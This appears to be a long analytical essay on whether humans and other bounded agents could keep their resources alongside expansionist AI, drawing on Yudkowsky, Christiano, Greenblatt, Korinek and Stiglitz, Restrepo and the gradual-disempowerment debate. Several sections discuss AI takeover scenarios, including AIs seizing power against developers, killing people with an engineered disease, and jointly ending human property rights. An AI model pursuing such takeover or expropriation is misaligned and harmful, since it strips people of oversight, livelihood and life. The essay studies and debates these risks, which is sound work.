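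In an endless universe, even that slight delay would eventually be decisive. But the universe's expansion is carrying distant galaxies away, so probes can reach only those within some billions of light-years. The table shows how far a faster lineage would have to travel to overtake a rival with a 10-light-year head start.

| Speed advantage | Distance needed to overtake |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1,000 light-years |
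| 1 part in a million | 10 million light-years |
| 1 part in a billion | 10 billion light-years |
| 1 part in a trillion | 10 trillion light-years |

A speed advantage would therefore start to matter at around one part in a billion. An advantage of 1 percent would let the faster lineage take nearly everything beyond its rival's own neighborhood, while an advantage of one part in a trillion would never matter.

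Locusts might get above that line by burning resources that other agents want to keep. A locust that reached a galaxy could consume all of it to get to the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people, or even paperclips, would be reluctant to do the same. As the first section explained, a locust would also gain nothing from an agreement to slow down.

It is unclear how much faster a locust could travel by burning more of its resources. Nothing travels faster than light, so a probe already moving at 99 percent of light speed can gain at most about 1 percent. Reaching 99.9 percent takes 3.5 times as much energy as reaching 99 percent. Even these speeds take little energy compared with the output of a star. With perfect efficiency, one second of the Sun's output could bring about 700,000 tons of probes to 99 percent of light speed, though stopping them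 would take more. An agent that spared nearly all of its star could therefore travel almost as fast as one that burned everything. But a speed advantage of one part in a million could be enough, so the question remains open.

An agent could also burn resources to send more probes instead of faster ones. Suppose two agents each own half a galaxy and compete for a second galaxy, which they divide in proportion to the resources each uses in the contest. A *builder* here is an agent that values whatever it has left at the end, while the locust uses everything it has.

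| Contest | Builder spends | Builder ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Two builders agree not to race | Almost nothing | 1.00 galaxies |
| Two builders race | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A builder races a locust | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Against the locust, the builder does best by spending 0.21, and the locust takes 71 percent of the second galaxy. The builder could match the locust by spending its entire half galaxy, but it would then win half of the second galaxy and have only 0.5 in total. This might still be worthwhile if many more galaxies lay ahead, because the builder would enter the next contest on equal terms and could keep whatever it won in the final one. A patient builder can therefore preserve its share, but it loses everything it spends along the way.

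The strategy-stealing assumption seems to hold fairly well between two agents that both want as much as possible, but it helps bounded agents much less. A builder can sacrifice its first galaxy to gain later ones, while a bounded agent may want only its home. If humans burned the Solar System to keep up with a locust, for example, they would lose what they were competing to protect.

### Taking the frontier and the home territory at once

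Bounded agents can do without distant galaxies as long as expansionists leave them alone, but a frontier does not guarantee that. Cane toads spread to Western Australia and stayed in Queensland. An AI lineage could do the same even more easily, because it can launch one copy and leave another running at home. If spreading takes few resources, the trade-off that protects slow competitors in the ecological model barely applies.

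Hanson's analysis implies that expansionists originating on Earth would probably take whatever was quick to exploit here before they left. In his analysis, a colony at the front launches its seeds only when its local growth is slowing, because until then it gains more by growing where it is. Hanson infers that colonists with the kind of preferences selection favors would not leave the Solar System until economic growth here had slowed. Humans might inherit the resources that are slow to exploit, but farmland, metals and sunlight near Earth look like resources that could be exploited quickly.

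A frontier also cannot absorb exponential growth for long. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year near the Sun, so a front moving at the speed of light would take in roughly 17,000 stars in its first century. A population that began by using everything the Sun provides and grew by 10 percent a year would need more stars than the front had reached after about 103 years. At 3 percent a year, this would take about 500 years. Expansionists in the interior would then have no new stars within reach and could grow only by using the ones they had passed over.

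Hanson's defensive advantage only partly answers this question, because it depends on the great distance between stars. It might protect Earth against colonists returning from elsewhere, but expansionists that start on Earth would not have to cross that distance. Whether bounded agents could hold out against expansionist neighbors depends on the resources that attack and defense require, which a later section covers.

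A frontier would still help bounded agents if they already controlled Earth securely. An expansionist would then often find it easier to reach an empty site than to take Earth, so open space would reduce some of the pressure on Earth, at least until the nearby sites filled up. The frontier would not give the bounded agents that control, so they would have to establish it first.

Bounded agents would have the most influence early on, so if they want to set terms for how others expand, they would have to do so before the fastest colonists are out of reach. Hanson points out that while the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating rapidly, later and richer expeditions can overrun any colonists who break away. Once that growth slows and the frontier is far enough away, nobody at home can effectively threaten or reward the colonists.

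## If bounded agents need very little, will they be left with it?

Even if humans could neither threaten nor reward an expansionist AI, they might survive because they need so little. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that controlled the rest of the Solar System would give up very little by leaving Earth its share, though it would still need some reason to do so.

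### The billionaire's $77

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2024 essay on sunlight, published by MIRI, makes this point with a comparison. The French businessman Bernard Arnault had a fortune of about $170 billion, and $77 is about the same fraction of that fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault would not send a stranger $77 just because he could afford it. Similarly, an AI would leave a gap for Earth in its swarm of solar collectors only if it wanted something the gap made possible.

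The argument refutes the claim that Earth is safe simply because the Solar System is large, and Yudkowsky says in a follow-up that he meant to refute only that claim. He also believes that AI will not care about humans, but the $77 comparison does not show this. An AI that cared slightly might still spare Earth.

Commenters on the MIRI essay found several weaknesses in the comparison. Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times $77. He has a good reason to refuse strangers, since giving $77 to everyone alive would cost over $600 billion, whereas an AI would have only one Earth to spare. Humans would also be asking to keep something they already have. Other commenters replied that an AI could spend a billionth of its resources in countless ways, and that Earth stands out only to an AI that already cares about it.

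That reply seems right for an indifferent AI. Yudkowsky also asks why the Solar System would need to be large if people could make an AI care about humans. One answer is that size might matter if the AI cared only a little, because sparing Earth would take a smaller share of its resources in a larger Solar System.

### What trade does and does not guarantee

Humans might instead trade for their sunlight. Economists have known since David Ricardo, in the early 19th century, that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, a principle called *comparative advantage*. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

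| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns | Total work without trade | Total work with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is faster at both tasks, but its advantage is greater for buns. With trade, it makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they exchange 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country ends up with 30 buns and 30 hot dogs, and works less than it would without trade.

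The principle compares trading with not trading. It leaves out the option of taking what the other party owns. Freedonia gains one hour of work from trade. If Sylvania's land would save it three hours, and seizing the land would cost one hour, Freedonia would gain two hours by seizing it (these last figures are invented). More generally, a purely self-interested agent does better by taking when:

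value of the property − cost of taking it > gain from trade

Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of the Americas. Native Americans could talk, trade and sign treaties with the settlers but still lost most of their land.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee earning enough to live on. Suppose a horse needs $10 of feed and stabling a day, and a truck can do the horse's work for $4. The horse's work is still worth up to $4 a day, but that doesn't cover its keep. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived. After horses stopped being economically useful, people kept some because they liked having them around.

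AI could put human workers in a similar position. Freedonia trades because its hours are limited, but an AI can add hours by running another copy of itself. It would have no economic reason to pay a person more than the copy's cost, which might be less than the price of food.

Humans do have one protection that horses lacked, which is property. A person who owns a field can eat from it without selling labor, as long as nobody takes the field.

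### Losing a habitat to people who mean no harm

A species can lose its habitat even if nobody wants to hurt it. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of chimpanzees, which are endangered although many people care about them and work to protect them. Other people want the land where chimpanzees live and the wood on it, and are either indifferent to the animals or care more about something else. Humans have plenty of land elsewhere, but like the cane toads, they can spread without giving up what they already have. An AI could do the same.

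*If Anyone Builds It* argues that even an AI with limited goals might not be safe. If it wanted a few solar systems' worth of resources, it would still start on Earth, and it might make the planet uninhabitable in the process. It might also kill humans to stop them from building a rival AI. Soares argues that killing everyone would be easier than monitoring everyone forever. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* disagrees, and estimates that assigning several AI guards to each human would add little to the resources needed to keep the humans alive.

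The chimpanzee example may overstate the danger. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) points out that the species now at risk are those that are difficult or expensive to preserve. People often don't know the harm they do, struggle to coordinate, or have to put up with damage from the animals. A farmer who stops clearing forest may also lose a large part of the family's income, and the people who care most about chimpanzees usually live elsewhere. A very advanced AI would know what it was doing and could spare humans for a tiny part of its wealth. But if many AIs shared power, they could have the same trouble coordinating as humans do.

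### Would slight concern be enough?

Paul Christiano thinks AI might well care about humans a little. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Societies willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or on honoring gods they doubt exist. With so few resources at stake, even a very weak preference for or against keeping humans alive could decide whether an AI kills them.

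*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) reprints an exchange between Christiano and Soares. Christiano estimates that humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to helping weaker beings get what they want. Humans are only one example, because no other highly intelligent species has been observed, but it would be surprising if AI systems cared a million times less. Slight kindness would also use so few resources that selection would barely act against it.

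Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents. Early humans had to trade favors, for instance, and they used empathy to predict one another. Christiano replies that a long list of possible causes makes kindness look less unusual, since other minds would probably have causes of their own. AI systems learn by imitating humans, and their developers reward them for being kind, or at least for appearing to be. He concedes that training for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

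Soares doubts that humans have the kind of concern Christiano describes. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into beings that understood friendship. A giver can therefore reject an inexpensive option because they prefer a slightly different one. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he adds that human kindness depends on many details of how human minds work, and that a very different mind would probably fill in those details differently.

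*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, develops this objection by arguing that an AI would have to care about people in the right way, and that there are many wrong ways. It might grant every wish, including a wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count worms as people and build a paradise for them. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might also want to improve them, much as human conservationists might remove parasites from nature if they could.

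These examples give good reason to doubt that slight concern would produce a wonderful future, but weaker reason to expect extinction, since humans survive in most of them. Christiano answered that anyone trying to help other creatures would normally ask them, and would stop if they hated the result. During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat toward the view that an AI might keep humans alive but alter them.

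Bounded agents may also need less from an AI than this debate assumes, because being left alone would be enough. One commenter on Soares's essay suggests that AI systems trained on human culture may come to respect the boundaries of whatever beings already exist, without any special interest in humans. Such an AI would not try to improve anyone. Nobody knows whether training produces this attitude, or whether it would last as the AI grew more powerful.

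### What it would cost to spare humans

Expansionist AIs would probably lose more by delaying their growth than by giving up sunlight. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) considers a scenario in which AIs working against their developers' intentions seize nearly all power. Their industry would then expand fast enough to ruin Earth for humans unless they took care to prevent it. Greenblatt thinks that keeping humans alive would probably delay this expansion by less than a month, and that the AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

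A rough calculation supports the figure. A signal sent today could reach galaxies up to about 16 billion light-years away, and the universe's expansion shrinks that distance by about one light-year a year. A month's delay would therefore put about 15 trillionths of the reachable galaxies out of reach. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion. If each has 100 billion stars, the delay would put about 6 billion stars out of reach, or three-quarters of a star for every person alive.

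Whether slight concern for humans would outweigh this loss depends on the form it takes. An AI might set aside a fixed share of its resources for humans, as some people give part of their salary to charity. A share of one billionth would then be more than enough. But an AI might put a fixed value on each human life and compare the total with its loss. It would then accept a month's delay only if it valued a life at more than three-quarters of a star.

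A reader commenting on Greenblatt's article imagines an AI that values a star a thousand times as much as a human life. By the calculation above, this AI would give up at most 8 million stars to save everyone, so it would wait for about an hour. In a larger universe, such an AI would have to give up more stars to spare humans, because it would lose more with each day of delay. A bounded AI that wanted only one galaxy would lose nothing by waiting.

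Competition could make an AI lose much more by protecting humans. Suppose ten equally large AIs are racing for resources and each doubles in size every month. If one pauses for a month to protect humans, its share drops from 10 percent to about 5 percent. If all ten agree to pause, their shares stay the same and they lose only the 15 trillionths. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. In a race like this, slight concern for humans would do little to protect them, even if every AI had it.

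Redwood Research describes two other ways slight concern could fail. An impatient AI might regard a month's delay as a serious loss. Or an AI might never get around to protecting humans, just as people and organizations rarely act on their smallest priorities.

An AI that cared very little about people might also keep them alive in whatever way used the fewest resources. Greenblatt expects that preserving Earth would take more resources than moving humans into shelters, and that storing them as software might take only about a trillionth of the AI's resources. Humans in shelters would survive but lose nearly everything they now have.

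### What it would cost to take from them

Taking what others have can also leave an agent worse off than trading for it. A reply to *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the version of Yudkowsky's essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that billionaires trade with their workers and that large countries mostly leave small ones alone, including some with no army. Social scientists usually explain this by arguing that war tends to leave a country worse off than trade does. AI systems will also start out within a system of law and property, and unlike animals they will be able to make contracts with humans. It might therefore be easier for them to get rich under the existing rules than to overthrow them.

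This argument is strongest while AIs still need human workers, or while humans could do serious damage in a fight. Others expect that a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone with almost no effort or risk, for example with an engineered disease that spread before anyone noticed symptoms. If so, it would have reason to take what humans have even for a very small gain, unless it had some other reason to hold back.

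Its reputation might be such a reason. In the comments on the MIRI essay, one participant argues that an AI can't rule out meeting another powerful AI, perhaps one built by aliens, which might distrust a partner that had killed its creators. Sparing humans would be a way to appear trustworthy that used few resources. If it took a billionth of the AI's resources, and missing out on a partnership would lose the AI 1 percent, sparing humans would be worthwhile as long as the chance of preventing that loss was above one in 10 million.

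Another participant objected that a powerful AI would see humans as something like rocks, with which nobody makes agreements. Killing humans would then break no promise and wouldn't damage the AI's reputation. Such small probabilities are also hard to rely on, because opposing possibilities may be just as likely. For instance, a future partner might prefer an AI that had wasted nothing on its creators.

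### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement is over how likely the AIs are to have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because of their own values or because someone else would reward them for it. Greenblatt puts this chance at about 85 percent. He thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would be too weak, so the chance that it would exist and be enough is roughly 70 percent. The reader who proposed the exchange rate between lives and stars accepts most of this reasoning but puts the first figure at 10 to 15 percent, which would lower the 70 percent to about 10 if nothing else changed.

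Neither estimate has much evidence behind it, and Greenblatt describes his numbers as guesses. If an AI takeover happens, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at 25 percent. Some of those deaths would come from the takeover itself, since an AI that was still fairly weak might kill people to win. Slight concern for people would not prevent that, because by sparing them the AI would risk much more than a billionth of its resources.

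The two sides also imagine different situations. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to become so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by taking from humans. Their critics more often imagine many AIs that gain power gradually and have to deal with humans and one another along the way. In that case, AIs would lose more by taking from humans at first, but competition could mean they also lose more by sparing them.

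If property rights were secure, the AIs' feelings about humans would matter much less, because courts would stop the AIs from seizing what humans own. But courts depend on police and governments, and AIs might eventually be stronger than both. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Yudkowsky's essay describes how property rights could then end without any one AI rebelling. Once AIs produced everything, humans would live on income from property and taxes, and the AIs could all gain by agreeing to stop paying it.

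AIs would have one reason to refuse such an agreement, though this is an inference. An AI that expects newer models to overtake it might want a rule that protects owners after they lose power. But AIs could agree to protect only one another's property. Humans would be safer if AIs could not easily protect their own property without also protecting humans' property, for instance because humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies and relied on the same courts.

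## Does a growing share for expansionists make everyone else poorer?

Suppose courts protect everyone's property, so expansionists can gain resources only by producing them or buying them from willing sellers. Their share of the world's income might still grow enormously. Whether this makes bounded agents poorer depends on how fast total income grows and how the prices of the things bounded agents need change.

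### Income, share and prices

Suppose total income is 100 and bounded agents receive 50 percent of it. If the total rises to 1,000 while their share falls to 10 percent, their income doubles from 50 to 100, because the total grew tenfold while their share shrank only fivefold.

Now suppose that housing is in fixed supply and its price rises fourfold over the same period. The new income buys only half as much housing as the old one did, but the group could still be better off, depending on how much it used to spend on housing. If it spent 10 of its 50 on housing, the same housing and other goods now cost 80, which leaves 20 to spare. If it spent 25, they now cost 125, which is more than its new income. The group can no longer afford what it had if housing took more than a third of its old income, so poorer households, which tend to spend a larger share of their income on housing, are more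 likely to lose.

At a workshop in December 2025, the economist Anton Korinek suggested discussing relative prices instead of lower costs. Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour, pays $200 for an hour of legal advice and rents a room for $20 a day. AI then learns to do both the worker's job and the lawyer's, and the wage and the legal fee both fall by 90 percent. The worker still has to work five hours to pay for an hour of legal advice. If the rent stays the same, the room now takes five hours of work instead of half an hour. Someone who lives on dividends of $40 an hour can buy ten times as much legal advice as before and still afford the room.

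### When land is scarce

AI makes work cheap because companies can keep adding copies, but nobody can add land.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) models a machine that can do anything a worker can. Output depends on total labor, human and machine, and on whatever else production requires. If the other requirement is factories and equipment, investors build more of them as machine labor becomes plentiful, and wages can end up where they started. If it is land, wages fall and landowners collect the gains.

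A simple version has 100 people and 100 units of land. Output is the square root of the product of land and labor, and one machine does the work of one person. Under competition, landowners and labor each receive half of all output.

| Machines | Total output | Wage per person | All human wages | All land rents | All machine earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.25 | 25 | 100 | 75 |
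| 9,900 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 500 | 495 |

Total output grows tenfold, but people who live only on wages lose 90 percent of their income. The income of someone who earns wages and also owns one unit of land rises from 1 to 5.05.

The landowners could restore the workers' old income by giving up 45 of their 500 in rents, or 9 percent. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that a tax on land does not discourage production, since the amount of land stays the same however heavily a government taxes it. But the 45 would restore only the amount of manufactured goods the workers can buy. Rent per unit of land has risen tenfold, so their old income would now rent a tenth as much land.

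Workers can lose in this way even if their wages don't fall. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a city where newly rich owners buy the homes near the center. Workers then have to live farther out and spend more time commuting.

### When only computing power is scarce

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. Restrepo assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, that the supply of computing power grows without limit, and that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. AGI here means AI that can do all economically valuable work, including physical work, given enough computing power.

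The model divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can grow without more *supplementary* work, which might include live performance and hospitality. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. In both kinds of work, nobody can earn more than the value of the computing power that could replace them. Output keeps growing with the supply of computing power but wages level off, so labor's share of income falls toward zero.

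Labor's share of income would drop below 1 percent only after the world's computing capacity had grown between 8 million and 800 million times, assuming that each worker is worth one brain's computing power and all 8 billion people work. This range is based on estimates Restrepo cites of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all of today's computers.

Yet in this model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would produce as much as they used to earn. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible in a market that already uses everyone efficiently. So they must earn at least as much as before.

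The result applies to workers as a group, and those with particular skills can still lose. If computing power is the main limit on automation, change is gradual and total wages rise throughout. If software is the main limit, wages in an occupation can drop suddenly when software becomes able to do the last task that still required a person.

The argument also fails if production needs land, as Restrepo acknowledges. In the example above, one person with one unit of land can produce 1 unit of output without machines. Once there are 9,900 machines, renting that land costs 5, so the zone without AI could not pay its rent. Restrepo replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, wages and rents together would still rise. In the table, they rise from 100 to 505, but the increase only helps people who receive some of the rent.

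Studies from 2026 add distinctions but don't settle the question. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whose skills complement AI earn more as output grows, while those whom AI can replace earn no more than the price of AI during the transition. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit on growth will be people's capacity to check what AI systems produce. This would keep some human work valuable, but companies would be tempted to skip the checking. Measured output could then rise sharply even though much of it was worth little to anyone. If so, the total of 1,000 in the opening example would overstate how rich the world had become. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the main growth models and calls their forecasts "radically assumption-sensitive". The assumption about land and energy seems to matter most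 for bounded agents.

### Two populations and one planet

Korinek and Stiglitz also consider AI systems that nobody owns and that spend their income on maintaining and copying themselves. They compare the result to the theory of Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that a population grows until its members can barely support themselves. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, sets this out formally. Humans and machines are two populations that share resources in fixed supply, such as land and energy. Each follows the rule:

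next period's population = G(x) × this period's population

Here x is how much each member consumes and G is a growth factor that depends on x. Machines become better at producing things and need less and less to make another machine, while human biology hardly changes.

In the land example, suppose a machine needs 0.05 units of output to maintain itself and a person needs 0.2. Machines multiply as long as they earn more than 0.05, so their number stops growing at 9,900. People without land earn less than they need once there are more than 525 machines, when total output is 2.5 times its original level. This resembles Tilman's rule that the population able to live on the least of a scarce resource outcompetes the others.

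But people, unlike plants, can own resources such as land. A landowner in the example has an income of 5.05, about 25 times what a person needs, even though machines can keep running on far less. Secure ownership therefore works like a separate niche in ecology, because it keeps part of a shared resource out of the competition. This comparison is an inference, but secure ownership is the main reason the ecological result might not apply.

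The early stages of such a race could be very pleasant for humans. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that at first the machines would mostly need things humans care little about, such as silicon, and that trade with them would make humanity richer. Competition for land and energy would come later. Even then, the population might shrink without anyone starving, because people might decide they could not afford to raise as many children as they wanted.

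To prevent this, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a kind of human "reservation", in which humans keep enough land and a permanent right to enough energy, and the law forbids them to sell either to AI systems. The ban matters because humans may be less patient than machines, and machines that could earn more from the land would offer more for it. Suppose a unit of land earns 1 a year and its owner sells it for 20. If the seller invests the 20 at 5 percent interest and spends the income, they will still receive 1 a year when the land is earning 5. A seller who foresaw the increase would demand a higher price, but not everyone would foresee it. A regular payment that rose with the price of land and energy would be an alternative to the ban.

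Even among humans, owners who reinvest the most would grow richer relative to the rest. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) argues that full automation would make inequality grow with no obvious end. In the past, returns on capital eventually fell as it accumulated, because each extra tool needed a worker and the shortage of workers raised wages. If machines did all the work, this would no longer happen. Trammell and Patel see a progressive worldwide tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) objects that their case combines several separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax.

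Extreme inequality is not the same as poverty, however, and a bounded owner may not mind ending up with a tiny share.

### From a small share to no influence

All of this assumes that property stays secure, but a falling share could itself make it less secure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people reasonably well because neither could function without them. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police. If AI did all this work, a government would lose much of its reason to keep its citizens educated and content, and a strike or an uprising would no longer threaten it.

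Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off but have less and less influence over the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs in a world that is rich by economic measures. The first can develop into the second because losses in one area weaken people's defenses in others. For example, companies that profit from AI can spend some of that money lobbying for rules that favor AI, and then profit more. Companies might also stop making some goods for humans once humans account for very little of total spending.

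Redistribution does not fully solve the problem. When people live on government payments instead of wages, the government gains power over them, and they lose the power over it that came from paying taxes. In the land example, making up the workers' losses takes 9 percent of rents when output is 1,000, and would take only 1 percent if machines multiplied until output reached 10,000. Workers would have less and less power to insist on this compensation, even as it took a smaller share of the landowners' income.

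The most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages may disappear but denies that humans as a whole would lose control. Humans own the capital, and AI advisers could invest it for them as skillfully as AI systems invest their own. If AI systems can own property and earn wages, they will multiply until those wages barely cover their upkeep, and governments could tax whatever is left. In the last row of the table, for example, machines earn almost as much as landowners but need all of it to keep running.

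This critic thinks power would more likely end up with a small group of humans. Only a few governments and companies lead in AI, and truthful AI advisers could warn their leaders before they lost control. The critic sees little reason why all of them would let it happen. The critic thinks that all humans losing power, despite having AI that does what they want, is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

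Defenders of the original argument reply that people can own something in name without controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king no longer decides how to spend it. But the loss of that power was neither gradual nor unnoticed. One king was executed and another deposed before their successors gave up most of what remained. A better reply is that wages are a form of insurance. A worker whose savings are stolen can earn more money, while someone who lives entirely on investments can lose everything at once.

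*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) notes that before the Industrial Revolution, a small landed aristocracy owned nearly all the capital in most societies, yet it did not go on to dominate the industrial economy. So owning today's capital does not guarantee a constant share of tomorrow's. This is less worrying for a bounded agent. British landowners lost much of their rent after the 1870s because cheap grain was arriving from America, but that would not have hurt an owner who wanted only enough to eat.

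Other critics doubt that people would be so passive. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) predicts that AI will be fairly decentralized, with many human owners and plenty of checks and balances. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In real societies, people interpret what is happening and organize against it, often before the event they fear, much as a rumor can start a run on a healthy bank. This makes a gradual, unresisted loss of power less likely, though the resulting conflict could also do a lot of damage.

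Timing could weaken the resistance. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise for years and then collapse shortly before machines can do every task. Workers would seem to need protection least while their wages were rising, which is also when they would have the most power to demand it.

Competition between countries might also force governments to neglect people they would prefer to look after. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* reports that Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that competitive pressure sometimes makes states treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell responded with a model in which two rival states can reach a stable outcome that preserves citizens' welfare. The summary concludes that the best available plan is still roughly to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

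The critics make a good case that some humans would keep their wealth and influence as long as AI systems do what their owners want. But labor receives about 60 percent of US national income, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and a great many people own almost nothing that would replace their wages. For them, a world run by a few rich humans could be as dangerous as one run by expansionist AI, especially if those humans were also expansionists.

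### When a falling share is harmless

A bounded group can safely let its share fall if three conditions hold:

1. Somebody enforces its ownership, even against parties that are much richer than it is.
2. It has enough income from capital or transfers to replace any wages it loses.
3. The supply of what it needs can grow, so that prices do not rise faster than its income.

The first condition is essential, but the other two can partly replace each other. The table assumes that ownership is secure.

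| Main source of support | Supply of necessities can grow | Supply of necessities is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the necessities directly | Safe | Safe unless it sells them |
| Owns other capital or receives transfers | Safe if the income is sufficient | Safe only if the income keeps up with prices |
| Lives by wages | Safe as a group in Restrepo's model, though some workers may lose | Likely to become poorer |

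A bounded owner has to save some of its income to keep up with rising prices. Suppose it has 1,000 in capital that returns 5 percent a year, while the price of necessities rises by 3 percent a year. To go on buying the same amount, the owner has to reinvest 30 of the 50 earned each year and live on the other 20. An expansionist that reinvests all 50 will still pull far ahead, but the bounded owner's standard of living stays the same. If the owner spent all 50 every year, that 50 would buy only half as much after about 23 years.

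Transfers could protect people who own nothing, but the sums are very large at first. Paying $10,000 a year to each of the world's 8 billion people would take $80 trillion, or around two-thirds of what the world now produces. If output grew tenfold and prices stayed the same, the payments would take about 7 percent. But if rents and energy prices also rose tenfold, $10,000 would cover only a tenth as much housing and power. Giving people land, or a permanent share of the electricity supply, would protect them better than a payment fixed in dollars. A government would find it easier to buy those assets early, before expansionists had driven up their prices.

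## Must bounded agents grow to defend themselves?

If nobody enforces a bounded agent's property rights, the agent has to protect itself, and it may need far more resources for protection than for its goals. This *defensive accumulation*, gathering resources only to avoid displacement or attack, could make a bounded agent grow as fast as an expansionist.

### The security dilemma

Countries have long faced this problem, because no world government protects them. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes how many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on the windows protect a homeowner without threatening anyone, but Britain depended on imports, and any navy that could keep its shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War,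 the British feared invasion. The Germans knew that Britain could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on offensive forces. It also depends on whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
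|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Arms races are likely, and satisfied states behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can often all be fairly safe |
| Preparations look different | Aggression is possible, but satisfied states get some warning | Satisfied states have no reason to prepare for attack |

Mistaken beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage can be as dangerous as the weapons themselves. Before 1914, most European leaders thought attack had the advantage, so they armed heavily and felt pressure to strike first. During the war, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks the powers would have followed much safer policies if they had understood this beforehand.

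AI agents' defensive preparations might be hard to recognize as defensive, though this is an inference. A large data center could be used to run a business, protect a network or attack one, and a rival could not tell which from its size.

### What defense costs against a growing rival

Suppose a bounded agent needs 1 unit of resources for everything it wants, and must also hold defenses worth a fraction θ of its rival's stock. The rival starts with 1 unit and doubles every year. After t years, the bounded agent needs a total of:

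1 + θ × 2^t

If θ is 1 percent, defense takes 0.01 units at first and about 10 units after ten years, which is ten times what the agent wants for itself. A smaller θ only delays this growth. At 0.1 percent, defense reaches 10 units about 3.3 years later.

The outcome changes if the resources needed for defense rise more slowly than the rival's stock. The table compares θ = 1 percent with a requirement that rises as the square root of the rival's stock and one that levels off at 2 units. All figures are invented.

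| Year | Rival's stock | Cost at 1 percent | Cost rising as the square root | Cost leveling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.32 | 1.8 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 10,486 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 10.7 million | 328 | 2.0 |

If the resources needed for defense level off as the rival grows, the bounded agent can stay small however large its rival becomes. If they stay proportional to the rival's size, the bounded agent must eventually double every year, as its rival does, until the world runs out of resources. In a world with 10,000 units of resources, the rival would stop at 9,900 and the bounded agent would hold the other 100, of which it would need 99 for defense.

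Real values of θ can be much higher than 1 percent. Before the First World War, for example, Britain's policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined (Smith 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*).

### How satisfied sides can start an arms race

The model above has one side that grows regardless and one that responds. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, wrote equations for two sides that respond to each other. If x and y are their levels of arms, then:

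dx/dt = k × y − a × x + g

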